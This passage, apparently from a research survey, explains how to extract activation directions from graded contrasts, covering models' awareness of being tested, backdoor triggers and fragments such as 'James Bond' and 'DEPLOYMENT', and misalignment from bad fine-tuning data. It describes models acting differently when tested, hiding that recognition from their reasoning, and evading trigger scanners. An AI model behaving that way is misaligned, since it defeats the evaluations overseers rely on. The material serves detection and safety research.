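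Several precautions reduce these side effects. One is to replace intensity words with numbers, as both studies by Karny and colleagues did, although the model that turns the numbers into system prompts may put the words back. Both studies also fixed the prompts at three sentences. In the first study, shorter prompts had produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

The instruction also remains in the context while the model answers, so it can affect the activations directly. Martorell and Bianchi avoided this when they validated their probes. They generated answers under an instruction, such as to respond in the happiest way possible, then removed the instruction before measuring the probe scores on the answers. The same step works for extracting a direction, but any emphasis or extra length in the answers remains.

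Another option is to vary a fact instead of the wording. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test that Anthropic describes, a user says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the activations just before the answer move further along the "afraid" direction and less far along the "calm" one. The test checked existing directions, but similar prompts could also be used to extract a new one. Frising and Balcells's character descriptions likewise vary a trait without naming a level, and the realism of a test scenario can be varied in the same way.

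Changing a fact in the prompt to vary the trait also changes other properties. A larger overdose, for example, makes the prompt more urgent and more medical. To separate the trait from a property that always rises with it, researchers need a crossed design, which varies the two independently.

### The dose in the prompt and the strength of steering

Researchers also plot behavior against steering strength and call the result a dose-response curve. The dose in that curve is the multiple of the finished direction that they add later, not the level in the prompt, which determines the activations used to compute the direction.

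Zeng and colleagues measured how trait scores changed with steering strength. From no steering to the strongest setting, Qwen3-8B's scores rose by an average of 21.4 points on 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, but by only 3.8 points on the nine traits related to carrying out tasks. Steering always moves the activations along one straight line, so a smooth curve of score against steering strength does not show that prompts move them along that line too.

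The slope formula gives the change in activation per point on the judge's scale, so adding 30 times the slope should raise the judged score by about 30 points if everything is linear. If the score rises much less, the direction may contain a lot besides the trait, or the model's behavior may not respond linearly.

Frising and Balcells' results illustrate the second possibility. They gave the steered model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As they increased the steering strength, the model's choices changed in jumps at unequal intervals, even though the direction came from finely graded scores. Some jumps are inevitable when the model must choose whole statements. In open-ended answers, steering had little influence, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it.

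Frising and Balcells' model produced gibberish at strengths above 0.4, whereas Zeng and colleagues used strengths up to 2.5. These numbers are not comparable because the directions differ in length and were added in different places. Frising and Balcells added theirs at the last token of the input in every layer, while Zeng and colleagues added theirs in one layer at every step. A researcher therefore has to tune the steering strength separately for each new direction, however carefully they chose the levels in the prompts.

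## Grading how real a test scenario looks

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better, so researchers want a direction for detecting this recognition or steering against it. Pairs meant to contrast tests with real use rarely have a side free of the recognition, because researchers write both halves of most pairs, or have models write them, and the model may take both for tests.

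### Telling the model whether it is in a test

Clean contrast pairs usually state outright whether the model is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair saying "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences between the activations at the last token and used the result as a probe in six open models. They then tested how well the probe separated real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random MASK question as more test-like than a random WildChat conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

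Heidari and colleagues then had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how openly each answer to a MASK question showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The probe predicted the ratings about as poorly as random directions did, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. Steering with the direction still raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Other steering experiments support this. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* took its vector from a model before training it to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests. The vector still suppressed the trained behavior, even when the prompt contained a cue that the model had learned always means a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) is an early attempt to steer whether a model perceives a test. Its steering raised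 the rate at which QwQ-32B mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0%, or lowered it to 0.8%, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

None of this establishes which prompts a model recognizes as tests when nobody asks. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to provide that information. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training taught it to leave tests out of its written reasoning. A system prompt then told the model that it belonged to this family, and some versions added a statement about the situation. The table gives the share of answers with the symbol:

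| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

If the symbol tracks recognition, the gap in recognition between the "evaluation" and "deployment" labels is 0.91 on harmful requests but less than 0.02 on exam questions. On exam questions, the model therefore recognizes a test almost as often under "deployment", which was supposed to be the clean side, as under "evaluation". Donnelly and colleagues point out that the two labels don't exclude each other, since a deployed model can also face a test. "Not an evaluation" removed the symbol almost everywhere, but it also negates the condition under which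 the model had learned to print the symbol. The model may have followed that rule while still recognizing the prompt as a test.

Donnelly and colleagues also tested four directions built from contrasting prompts, including the one from the 16 pairs. Just before the model began to reason, these directions predicted the symbol with a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56 over four sets of prompts. But steering with the 16-pair direction raised the symbol's rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, or lowered it to 0.9%.

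The probe probably worked for Heidari and colleagues in large part because of their data. WildChat and MASK differ in topic and style as well as in purpose, whereas Donnelly and colleagues had to separate prompts within a single dataset. A direction can also work well for steering but poorly for reading, as the earlier comparison of predicting activations with predicting scores illustrates.

The target may also be more than one feature. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes thoughts such as "the user is testing my boundaries" from thoughts about a test of ability. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the symbol was associated with signs of an exam question but not with signs of a suspicious motive. A contrast between a realistic exam and an obvious safety test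 would therefore mix two kinds of awareness.

A contrast can also pick up differences in harmfulness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine contrasts on Kimi K2.5, four of them from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmful behavior as well as evaluation awareness.

### How much depends on the wording

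A researcher who tells a model whether it is being tested has to choose the wording. Noël wrote six framings that describe a test and six that describe real use, then paired each test framing with each real-use framing around identical task text. Each of the 36 pairs gave one direction in each of ten small open models.

The choice of tasks hardly affected the direction. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. A direction computed from a single task reached a cosine of 0.99 with the one computed from all the tasks. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37.

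Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all the framings, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the real-use framing. These shares imply that a direction from one pair is about 58 degrees from the common part. Averaging all 36 directions would reduce the angle to about 33 degrees, and using a dozen framings on each side would reduce it to about 25. The common part may still contain more than awareness. For example, if all the test framings sound more formal than the real-use framings, averaging won't remove that difference.

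Published studies have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests. They score a model by how far the AUROC at its best layer lies from 0.5. Noël calculated this score for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, keeping one test framing, about a monitored trial, and changing only the description of real use:

| Description of real use | Score, smallest model | Score, largest model | Correlation with size |
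|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends with size, and both results fall within this range.

Each correlation covers only four models, but each pair's trend largely reappeared when Noël split the test prompts in half, with a reliability of 0.87. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. The model itself accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and most of the rest came from how each model responded to each framing. A reliable ranking would take about nine pairs of framings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, but no number of framings would be enough if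 they differ only as much as Noël measured in Qwen2.5.

Noël also checked how high a direction with no information about tests would score. Noël took 204 pairs of prompts released by one of the earlier studies, reversed the sign of each pair's difference at random, which removes any consistent signal, and averaged the results. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

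One reason is that the score uses the best layer, which favors directions that do well by chance. Another is that these studies tested their probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, where the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the real prompts come from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction related to format will separate them to some degree.

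Noël criticizes the measurement and does not settle whether models represent being in a test. The 12 framings were also deliberately varied and are not a sample of what researchers usually write.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured the effect of format in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on benchmark questions and real user prompts of similar length separated the two almost perfectly. When another model rewrote the user prompts as benchmark questions, the probe labeled 94.5% of them as tests. Making the user prompts sound academic without changing their structure had almost no effect. Devbunova then trained a probe on data that included both formats for each purpose, and the error on the rewritten prompts fell to 7.2%.

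The second probe may have learned to detect the prompts' purpose, or only their source. All the conversational "tests" came from one dataset of dialogues, and a single model wrote all the benchmark-style user prompts.

### Making one scenario more or less realistic

A researcher can write two versions of the same scenario, one less realistic than the other, and subtract the activations, rather than telling the model about a test. Both versions may look like tests, so the contrast is one of degree. The wording changes from scenario to scenario, so much of its effect can average out, unlike that of a fixed framing, which adds the same wording to every pair. But varied wording also adds noise. In the released prompt pairs that Noël analyzed, which vary in wording, a direction from a single pair had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set.

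In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One original prompt is a chemistry question with four lettered options. In the rewritten prompt, a user says they have just made the compound in a lab and asks which of the same four candidates fits the data. The data and the answer stay the same.

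To measure test awareness without asking the model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. Measured awareness was no higher for the rewritten prompts than for the originals on any of the 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

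The measure moved as expected in two other comparisons. It was mostly higher on evaluations than in real use, where it flagged 4% of coding sessions. It also rose and fell when the researchers steered the model with the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons, because counting any one of 50 descriptions is arbitrary. In one blackmail evaluation, it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

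Rewriting a scenario to look more realistic reduces awareness, but it also changes other things. The chemistry rewrite adds a greeting and a personal story, drops the lettered options and sounds friendlier. A direction extracted from such pairs could represent casual conversation.

More rewriting also does not always reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues asked 36 open models to identify the test prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset. Even neutral paraphrases significantly reduced accuracy in 13 models, but they raised it in others. Stronger rewrites did not produce steadily larger changes. Researchers therefore have to measure how the levels rank in awareness for the model they are studying.

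Probes in the same experiment kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten prompts. Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewriting damages the model's answer but not its internal representation. But the probes may have detected a multiple-choice style that survived the paraphrasing, since word counts alone nearly separate the original prompts.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a way to make test scenarios gradually more realistic. In their tests, one model simulates the user and the environment for the target model. Before each action, the simulator drafts a candidate, a copy of the target criticizes whatever looks artificial, and the simulator revises the draft. The copy then picks the version that looks more like real use. More rounds of criticism and more candidates make the scenarios more realistic, so scenarios made with different numbers of rounds or candidates could serve as the levels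 of a graded contrast.

The levels differ in more than realism. As realism rose, the simulator followed the test's original purpose less closely, and the scenarios became longer, subtler and more gradual. The realism gains held among the tests that kept their original purpose, so a researcher can use only those. But even in those tests, a longer conversation or a better-hidden temptation can change the activations for reasons unrelated to awareness.

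Which details are made more realistic also matters. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds, in simulated workplaces where a model could misbehave, that a model's awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. More realistic emails and file names may do little if the model still finds evidence of an affair just before it is due to be replaced. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking also eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

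Making the surroundings more realistic keeps the task fixed but may barely change the model's awareness of being tested. A more plausible task does change that awareness, but it also changes the content the model processes. One solution is to vary only the details that make the task implausible, such as whether the model finds the evidence by chance or in the files it was asked to search.

### Asking which transcript looks more like a test

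To check that one version of a scenario looks more like a test than another, a researcher can show the target model a transcript of each and ask which one comes from a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* used eight wordings of this question and randomized the order of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulation that copies the tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the simulation's transcripts less test-like than those from the standard version of Petri, an open-source testing tool, in 74% of comparisons.

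Ahlqvist and colleagues instead compared each simulated transcript with a real one. Sonnet 4.6 judged the simulated transcript more realistic in 10% of pairs before the revisions and in 26% after them. The rate rose from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

Comparing several versions in pairs can also place them on one scale. A 74% preference for the second version over the first means odds of about 2.8 to 1. If a third version beats the second by the same margin, a standard model of paired comparisons predicts that it will beat the first at odds of about 8 to 1, or 89% of the time. A very different result would suggest that the judge isn't using a single scale, perhaps because one version looks like an exam and another like a safety test.

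Direct questions measure only what a model can tell when prompted, but counting spontaneous mentions is no better. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterward, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

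Behavior can also depend on awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write more type hints when tested, and resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in type hints between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another.

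### Nearly identical pairs

A researcher could go further and make the two halves of a pair almost the same. Suppose a real user asks whether a lease allows a rent increase and pastes in the document. One model summarizes the request, and another, given only the summary, writes a new request to match. The two halves then share a topic, a task and a rough length. They differ in whatever makes the invented request look invented, such as an overly tidy lease or a user who never makes a typo. Over many such pairs, accidental differences should cancel out.

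The remaining signal may be too weak to measure. If the model doesn't detect these small signs, its activations contain no recognition of the test for the subtraction to isolate, and the two separately written requests still add noise. An explicit statement about a test is much harder to miss. Researchers often develop their methods on open models that miss subtle signs and then want to apply them to stronger models that detect them, so the weak signal matters even if a model that can't recognize a test poses no problem for the tester.

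The UK AI Security Institute built pairs much like these. It took real Claude Code sessions from its own staff, had a model summarize the tasks, and ran the summaries through its simulation. With the tasks matched, most of the models it tested did worse than chance at picking out the simulated session, and even the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time. Tests that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests than real sessions did.

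Even the 62% may partly reflect differences in authorship rather than signs of simulation, since all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated sessions of its own.

Smaller models probably detect even less. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six open models to explain how they recognized tests. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking inputs. At around 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and the models more often recalled a benchmark or inferred the purpose of the question. The explanations may not match what happens inside the models, but a separate analysis of which tokens mattered agreed with them for the two models it covered. Matching the format would therefore remove most of the cues a small model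 uses.

Opus 4.8 picked out the real transcript in 98% of Ahlqvist and colleagues' pairs before the revisions. But the transcripts in each pair weren't matched by task, so the result doesn't show how well the model would distinguish nearly identical transcripts.

These percentages give a rough idea of how many more pairs a weaker contrast needs. Suppose a judge compares two noisy impressions that follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An accuracy of 62% then means that their averages are 0.43 standard deviations apart, and 98% means 2.9. If activations behaved the same way, the weaker contrast would need about 45 times as many pairs to estimate the direction equally well.

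However, Noël found an angle of 68 degrees between directions from different framings. Adding more pairs with the same framing would not reduce that error, whereas adding more pairs with nearly identical halves does reduce noise. Closely matched pairs are likely to give the better direction if the model can tell the halves apart and there are thousands of pairs. Explicit statements in many different wordings are safer for a small model or a few dozen pairs.

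A middle option is a graded contrast, in which the researcher runs the same task through a crude simulation and a better one, neither of which has to pass as real. Sonnet 4.5 reached 74% accuracy on such a comparison. By the calculation above, that corresponds to a difference of 0.91 spreads, which would require less than a quarter as many pairs as 62% accuracy would. It also makes sense to ask the target model to tell the versions apart before computing any direction. If it does no better than chance, the researcher should widen the gap in realism.

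Even when pairs are closely matched, they cannot separate the target model's recognition of a test from the signs that lead to that recognition. If one model writes every invented request, the direction may represent that model's prose style, whether or not the target model concludes that it is being tested. Using several writers and several kinds of flaw, such as implausible data in some pairs and missing files in others, keeps any one sign from dominating the direction.

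Sorting a model's reasoning by whether it recognizes a test avoids having to write either half of a pair. Donnelly and colleagues collected the original Qwen model's reasoning on many prompts and had a judge mark where it mentioned a test. The difference of means between marked and unmarked reasoning predicted the § symbol with a median AUROC of 0.66, better than any of the four directions from contrasting prompts. The AUROC was 0.79 on real conversations but close to chance on two of the four sets of prompts. The unmarked reasoning is probably contaminated too, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

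## Grading a backdoor trigger by showing part of it

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so the model passes any test that lacks the trigger. Someone may have planted the backdoor, or it may have arisen by accident from diluted bad data or from misbehavior tied to a context. Researchers who vary the realism of a test scenario have to guess which details the model responds to, but with a known backdoor they can add or remove those details directly.

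An inspector who knows the trigger can compare the same prompts with and without it. The two versions differ in the presence of some unusual words, the model's recognition of those words, and the behavior that follows. Showing only part of the trigger can help separate these three differences.

An inspector may also have only part of a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that prompts a suspect model to reproduce memorized training data, then searches the output for phrases that sharply change the model's behavior. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, but the phrases did not always match the original triggers. Triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to find. Starting from the known behavior, Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover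 such triggers in toy models but not in more realistic settings.

### What each comparison isolates

Suppose a trigger has two words and an activation has two numbers. Recognizing each word adds 1 to the first number. The behavior adds 4 to the second number only when both words are present.

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| Neither word | (0, 0) |
| Either word alone | (1, 0) |
| Both words | (2, 4) |

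Subtracting "neither" from "either" gives (1, 0), which is only recognition of a word. Subtracting "either" from "both" gives (1, 4), which is mostly the step that switches the behavior on and lies 14 degrees from it. The usual contrast subtracts "neither" from "both" and gives (2, 4), which lies 27 degrees from that step.

In this example, half the trigger produces none of the behavior. This threshold response breaks the assumption that half the dose moves the activations half as far. The behavior appears in full in contrasts that span the threshold and not at all in contrasts below it, however many prompts the researcher collects. A slope fitted through fragments of several lengths would mix recognition of the trigger with the behavior.

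A researcher with all four inputs can remove the recognition entirely:

both − first word only − second word only + neither = (0, 4).

This is the interaction, the effect the two words have together beyond their separate effects. Estimating it combines four averages instead of two, so if the noise is independent, it needs twice as many prompts per condition for the same accuracy. Filling the missing places with unrelated words also helps. For the trigger "James Bond", the other three inputs could be "James Henry", "Walter Bond" and "Walter Henry". All four then have about the same length, and the effect of the last word cancels.

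The interaction isolates the backdoor only if the words' ordinary effects are additive, and often they aren't. For example, "James Bond" suggests a spy, but neither word does so alone.

### How much behavior a fragment produces

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, studied this trigger in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The models classified texts by sentiment or toxicity, and training had tied "James Bond" to a wrong label. The table gives the share of test texts that received this label:

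| Words in the text | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 86% | 98% |
| James | 43% | 43% | 50% |
| Bond | 41% | 42% | 47% |
| James, one other word, Bond | 74% | 78% | 91% |
| James, two other words, Bond | 50% | 54% | 70% |
| James, twenty other words, Bond | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Tom Jerry (unrelated) | 20% | 19% | 20% |

The last row is roughly the models' ordinary error rate. With that subtracted, either word alone produces 31–38% of the full effect, and the two words' separate effects add up to only 65–73% of it. The combination therefore matters, but there is no sharp threshold. Reversing the words to "Bond James" significantly reduced the rate. Variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still produced some of the effect.

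The same fragment can activate the backdoor much more often in another model. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained Llama on several triggers made of similar words, "James" alone produced the wrong label in 71% of texts, and putting twenty words between the two trigger words barely reduced the effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured something closer to a full dose curve. Their trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 100 random samples of the trigger's tokens at each size, from none to all, and recorded how often the model produced its trained sentence. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token produced the sentence about half the time, and a vertical bar could be enough. Llama responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Neither model size nor training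 method clearly explained the differences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could stop a model from responding to near misses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied small models whose training paired such near misses, phrases that shared one of the trigger's words, with honest answers. The models answered questions about capital cities and agreed with a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Marble cascade". Deleting one token of the trigger cut the rate of agreement from 100% to an average of 5% across six triggers. The models' response is close to a pure threshold, probably because they were trained on these near misses.

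These average rates do not show whether a fragment activates the backdoor fully in some texts or weakly in all of them, so a contrast between the fragment and the whole trigger could be a mixture contrast or an intensity contrast. Comparing the probability of the wrong label in each text with and without the fragment would help distinguish the two.

A fragment can also shift the activations without changing the output, because a model that always picks its most probable answer changes its answer only when another becomes more probable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example, comparing a suspect model with a second one matched to it on activations. The suspect's trigger was text that sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. A plain question about the title of the fourth book would not set off the behavior, yet it produced the second-largest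 internal difference between the two models among 512 texts. This is weak evidence, since the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

Some reorderings of a trigger's parts can also weaken it much more than others. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open English-French model whose developers gave it a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make it continue an English text in French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five word orders. Fully reversing the order reduced the success rate to 69.8%.

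Shuffling the nine tokens across the words had a much larger effect. The model preferred French in only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The median preference for French over English, measured on the model's raw output scores, was −0.7 without a trigger, −0.5 with shuffled tokens and +5.5 with the intact trigger. In this model, the shuffled tokens moved the median only about 3% of the way from no trigger to the intact trigger.

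### When the trigger uses ordinary machinery

Even a contrast that spans the threshold may give a direction that has little to do with the backdoor. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested which attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry the trigger's effect in three sizes of Gaperon. They took each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger, inserted it into runs with a fake trigger, and measured how much more probable a French or German continuation became. They then repeated the test without a trigger, using text in the target language in place of the real trigger and English text in place of the fake one.

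Of the ten most influential heads in each test, three to six appeared in both lists. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by distinct heads across the two lists, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. The expected overlap for random lists is below 0.01. Contrasting prompts with and without the trigger may therefore return a general direction for writing French, which a researcher could find in a model with no backdoor.

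How much of this general direction appears probably depends on the layer. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms within the first 7.5–25% of the layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary French and English sentences and applied them to prompts with the trigger. In most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labeled these prompts as English. Yet disrupting the activation at the trigger's last token in these layers still removed the switch to French. At the final layer, the classifiers labeled the prompts as French. A contrast from the middle layers could therefore contain a trigger signal that differs from ordinary French. However, the direction for ordinary French was unstable after the first few layers, so the two signals are not necessarily perpendicular.

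In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these signals with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They looked for directions that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. At layer 15 of the 8B model, some directions in the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing or adding them hardly changed the model's behavior. Directions in the activation passed between layers had much more influence. Removing a selected group of them reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one direction made the model continue 89% of ordinary prompts in French.

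But a direction that steers well doesn't necessarily represent the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers. The autoencoders still had directions that switched ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. At the last layer, the direction that best detected the French trigger mainly promoted common French words, and adding or removing it had little effect on the output's language.

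Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary components in the same way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a possible parallel, in which adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the request's internal representation toward those of harmless requests. A trigger contrast in such a model might produce a general direction for harmlessness.

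### Finding trigger words in the weights

Khilar's method looks for triggers without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it estimates how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to that token, then compares the result with the same measurement in several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, the highest-ranked candidate was one of the trigger's tokens, which gives an inspector a fragment to start from. For the trigger "Quartz ledger", the method returned "ledger".

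The method needs the comparison with clean models. The raw token scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw scores measure is unrelated to a backdoor. Khilar tested three triggers both ways, and the method found all of them with the comparison and none without it.

Like the contrast between no trigger and part of one, the weights reveal the model's sensitivity to a word, not the step that switches the behavior on. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but a trigger token still ranked first. The main results cover one artificial task and models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Someone who knows the method can also train a model to evade it.

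### Controls for trigger fragments

The fullest control is to run the same fragments through a model without the backdoor, ideally another fine-tuned copy of the same original. The direction is then

v = (whole − part, with the backdoor) − (whole − part, without it).

The second difference removes what the words ordinarily mean together, such as the association of "James Bond" with spies. Any effect of fine-tuning that is the same for every prompt cancels in the first difference. For a backdoor planted during pretraining, as in Gaperon, a matching clean copy may not exist, so the researcher must rely on controls within one model.

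One control is to scramble the trigger, which keeps its words or tokens but should stop the behavior. The researcher has to check that it does. In Gaperon, most rearrangements of the three words would not work as controls because the model still switches to French, but shuffling the tokens works. Another control is to use unrelated phrases of the same length, which accounts for the effects of adding a phrase and shifting the position of later text. Lasnier and colleagues built ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matching the real one in total tokens and tokens per word.

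None of these controls removes the behavior itself. To target the hidden switch rather than the writing of French, the researcher also needs prompts that openly ask for French, such as the translation requests that Antoun and colleagues used.

| Control | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Same fragments in a model without the backdoor | Comparison with clean models' weights, by Khilar | Subtracting the two models' whole-minus-part differences |
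| Scrambled order | Effects on behavior and activations, by Kulumba and colleagues | Use as the lower side of a graded contrast |
| Unrelated phrases of equal length | Comparison with the whole trigger, by Lasnier and colleagues | Comparison with fragments of increasing size |

These studies test the controls separately, and none of them extracts a direction by subtracting the activations for part of a trigger from those for the whole trigger. The dose curves are also based on outputs, so it is still unknown whether the activations have a threshold at the same fragment size as the behavior.

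An independent measure of the behavior would help answer that question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes built from generic contrast pairs, with no knowledge of the trigger, detected with an AUROC above 0.99 when backdoored models were about to misbehave. A researcher could apply such a probe to trigger fragments of increasing size. If the probe's score stays flat until the behavior appears, the smaller fragments produce only recognition of the words. If the score rises earlier, some of the behavior is present in the activations before it appears in the output, and a contrast between two fragments might capture it.

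## Grading the share of bad data in training

The contrasts described so far use one model and two sets of text. A researcher can also run the same text through two versions of a model, such as copies fine-tuned on 10% and 50% bad data. Because the text is identical, differences in topic, length or tone cannot affect the vector, which captures only the differences between the two training runs. This method suits faults that arise in training and that prompts cannot reliably produce.

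### From training data to activations

The researcher builds several training sets of the same size with different shares of bad examples, and trains a copy of the original model on each with the same settings. All the copies then process a fixed collection of texts, and the researcher records activations at the same layer and the same tokens. If h_p(x) is the activation on text x of the copy trained with a share p of bad data, the direction is

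v = average over all texts x of [h_50%(x) − h_10%(x)].

The texts should be fixed rather than written by the copies themselves, because the copies' own answers would differ and bring back the nuisance properties that fixed text removes.

Most research on doses of bad training data concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training produces broad bad behavior. In the original case, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was fine-tuned only on insecure code but then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

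The algebra of mixture contrasts does not carry over to the share of bad data in training. In a mixture contrast, moving an answer from one set to another leaves its activation unchanged, so the set's average moves along a straight line. Training changes the model's weights, and so its activations on good and bad text alike. In a mixture contrast, such a shift was only an error added to the clean direction. When two copies trained on different shares of bad data read the same text, the shift is the whole difference between their activations. The algebra does not guarantee that this shift points toward the bad behavior or grows in proportion to the share of bad data.

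Some direct evidence suggests that a relevant part of the shift grows at low shares of bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, each with 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. They also tracked a sparse autoencoder direction they call the "toxic persona", which is active on text by morally questionable characters and causes misalignment when added to GPT-4o's activations. The model's activation along this direction rose substantially with only 5% bad data, when its misalignment score was still 0%.

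Two copies that both pass a behavioral test can therefore differ along a direction that matters. But Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona from models trained entirely on wrong answers. The persona's early rise shows that one component of the shift grows with the share of bad data, but it doesn't show that the whole shift keeps the same direction.

### Misbehavior that depends on context

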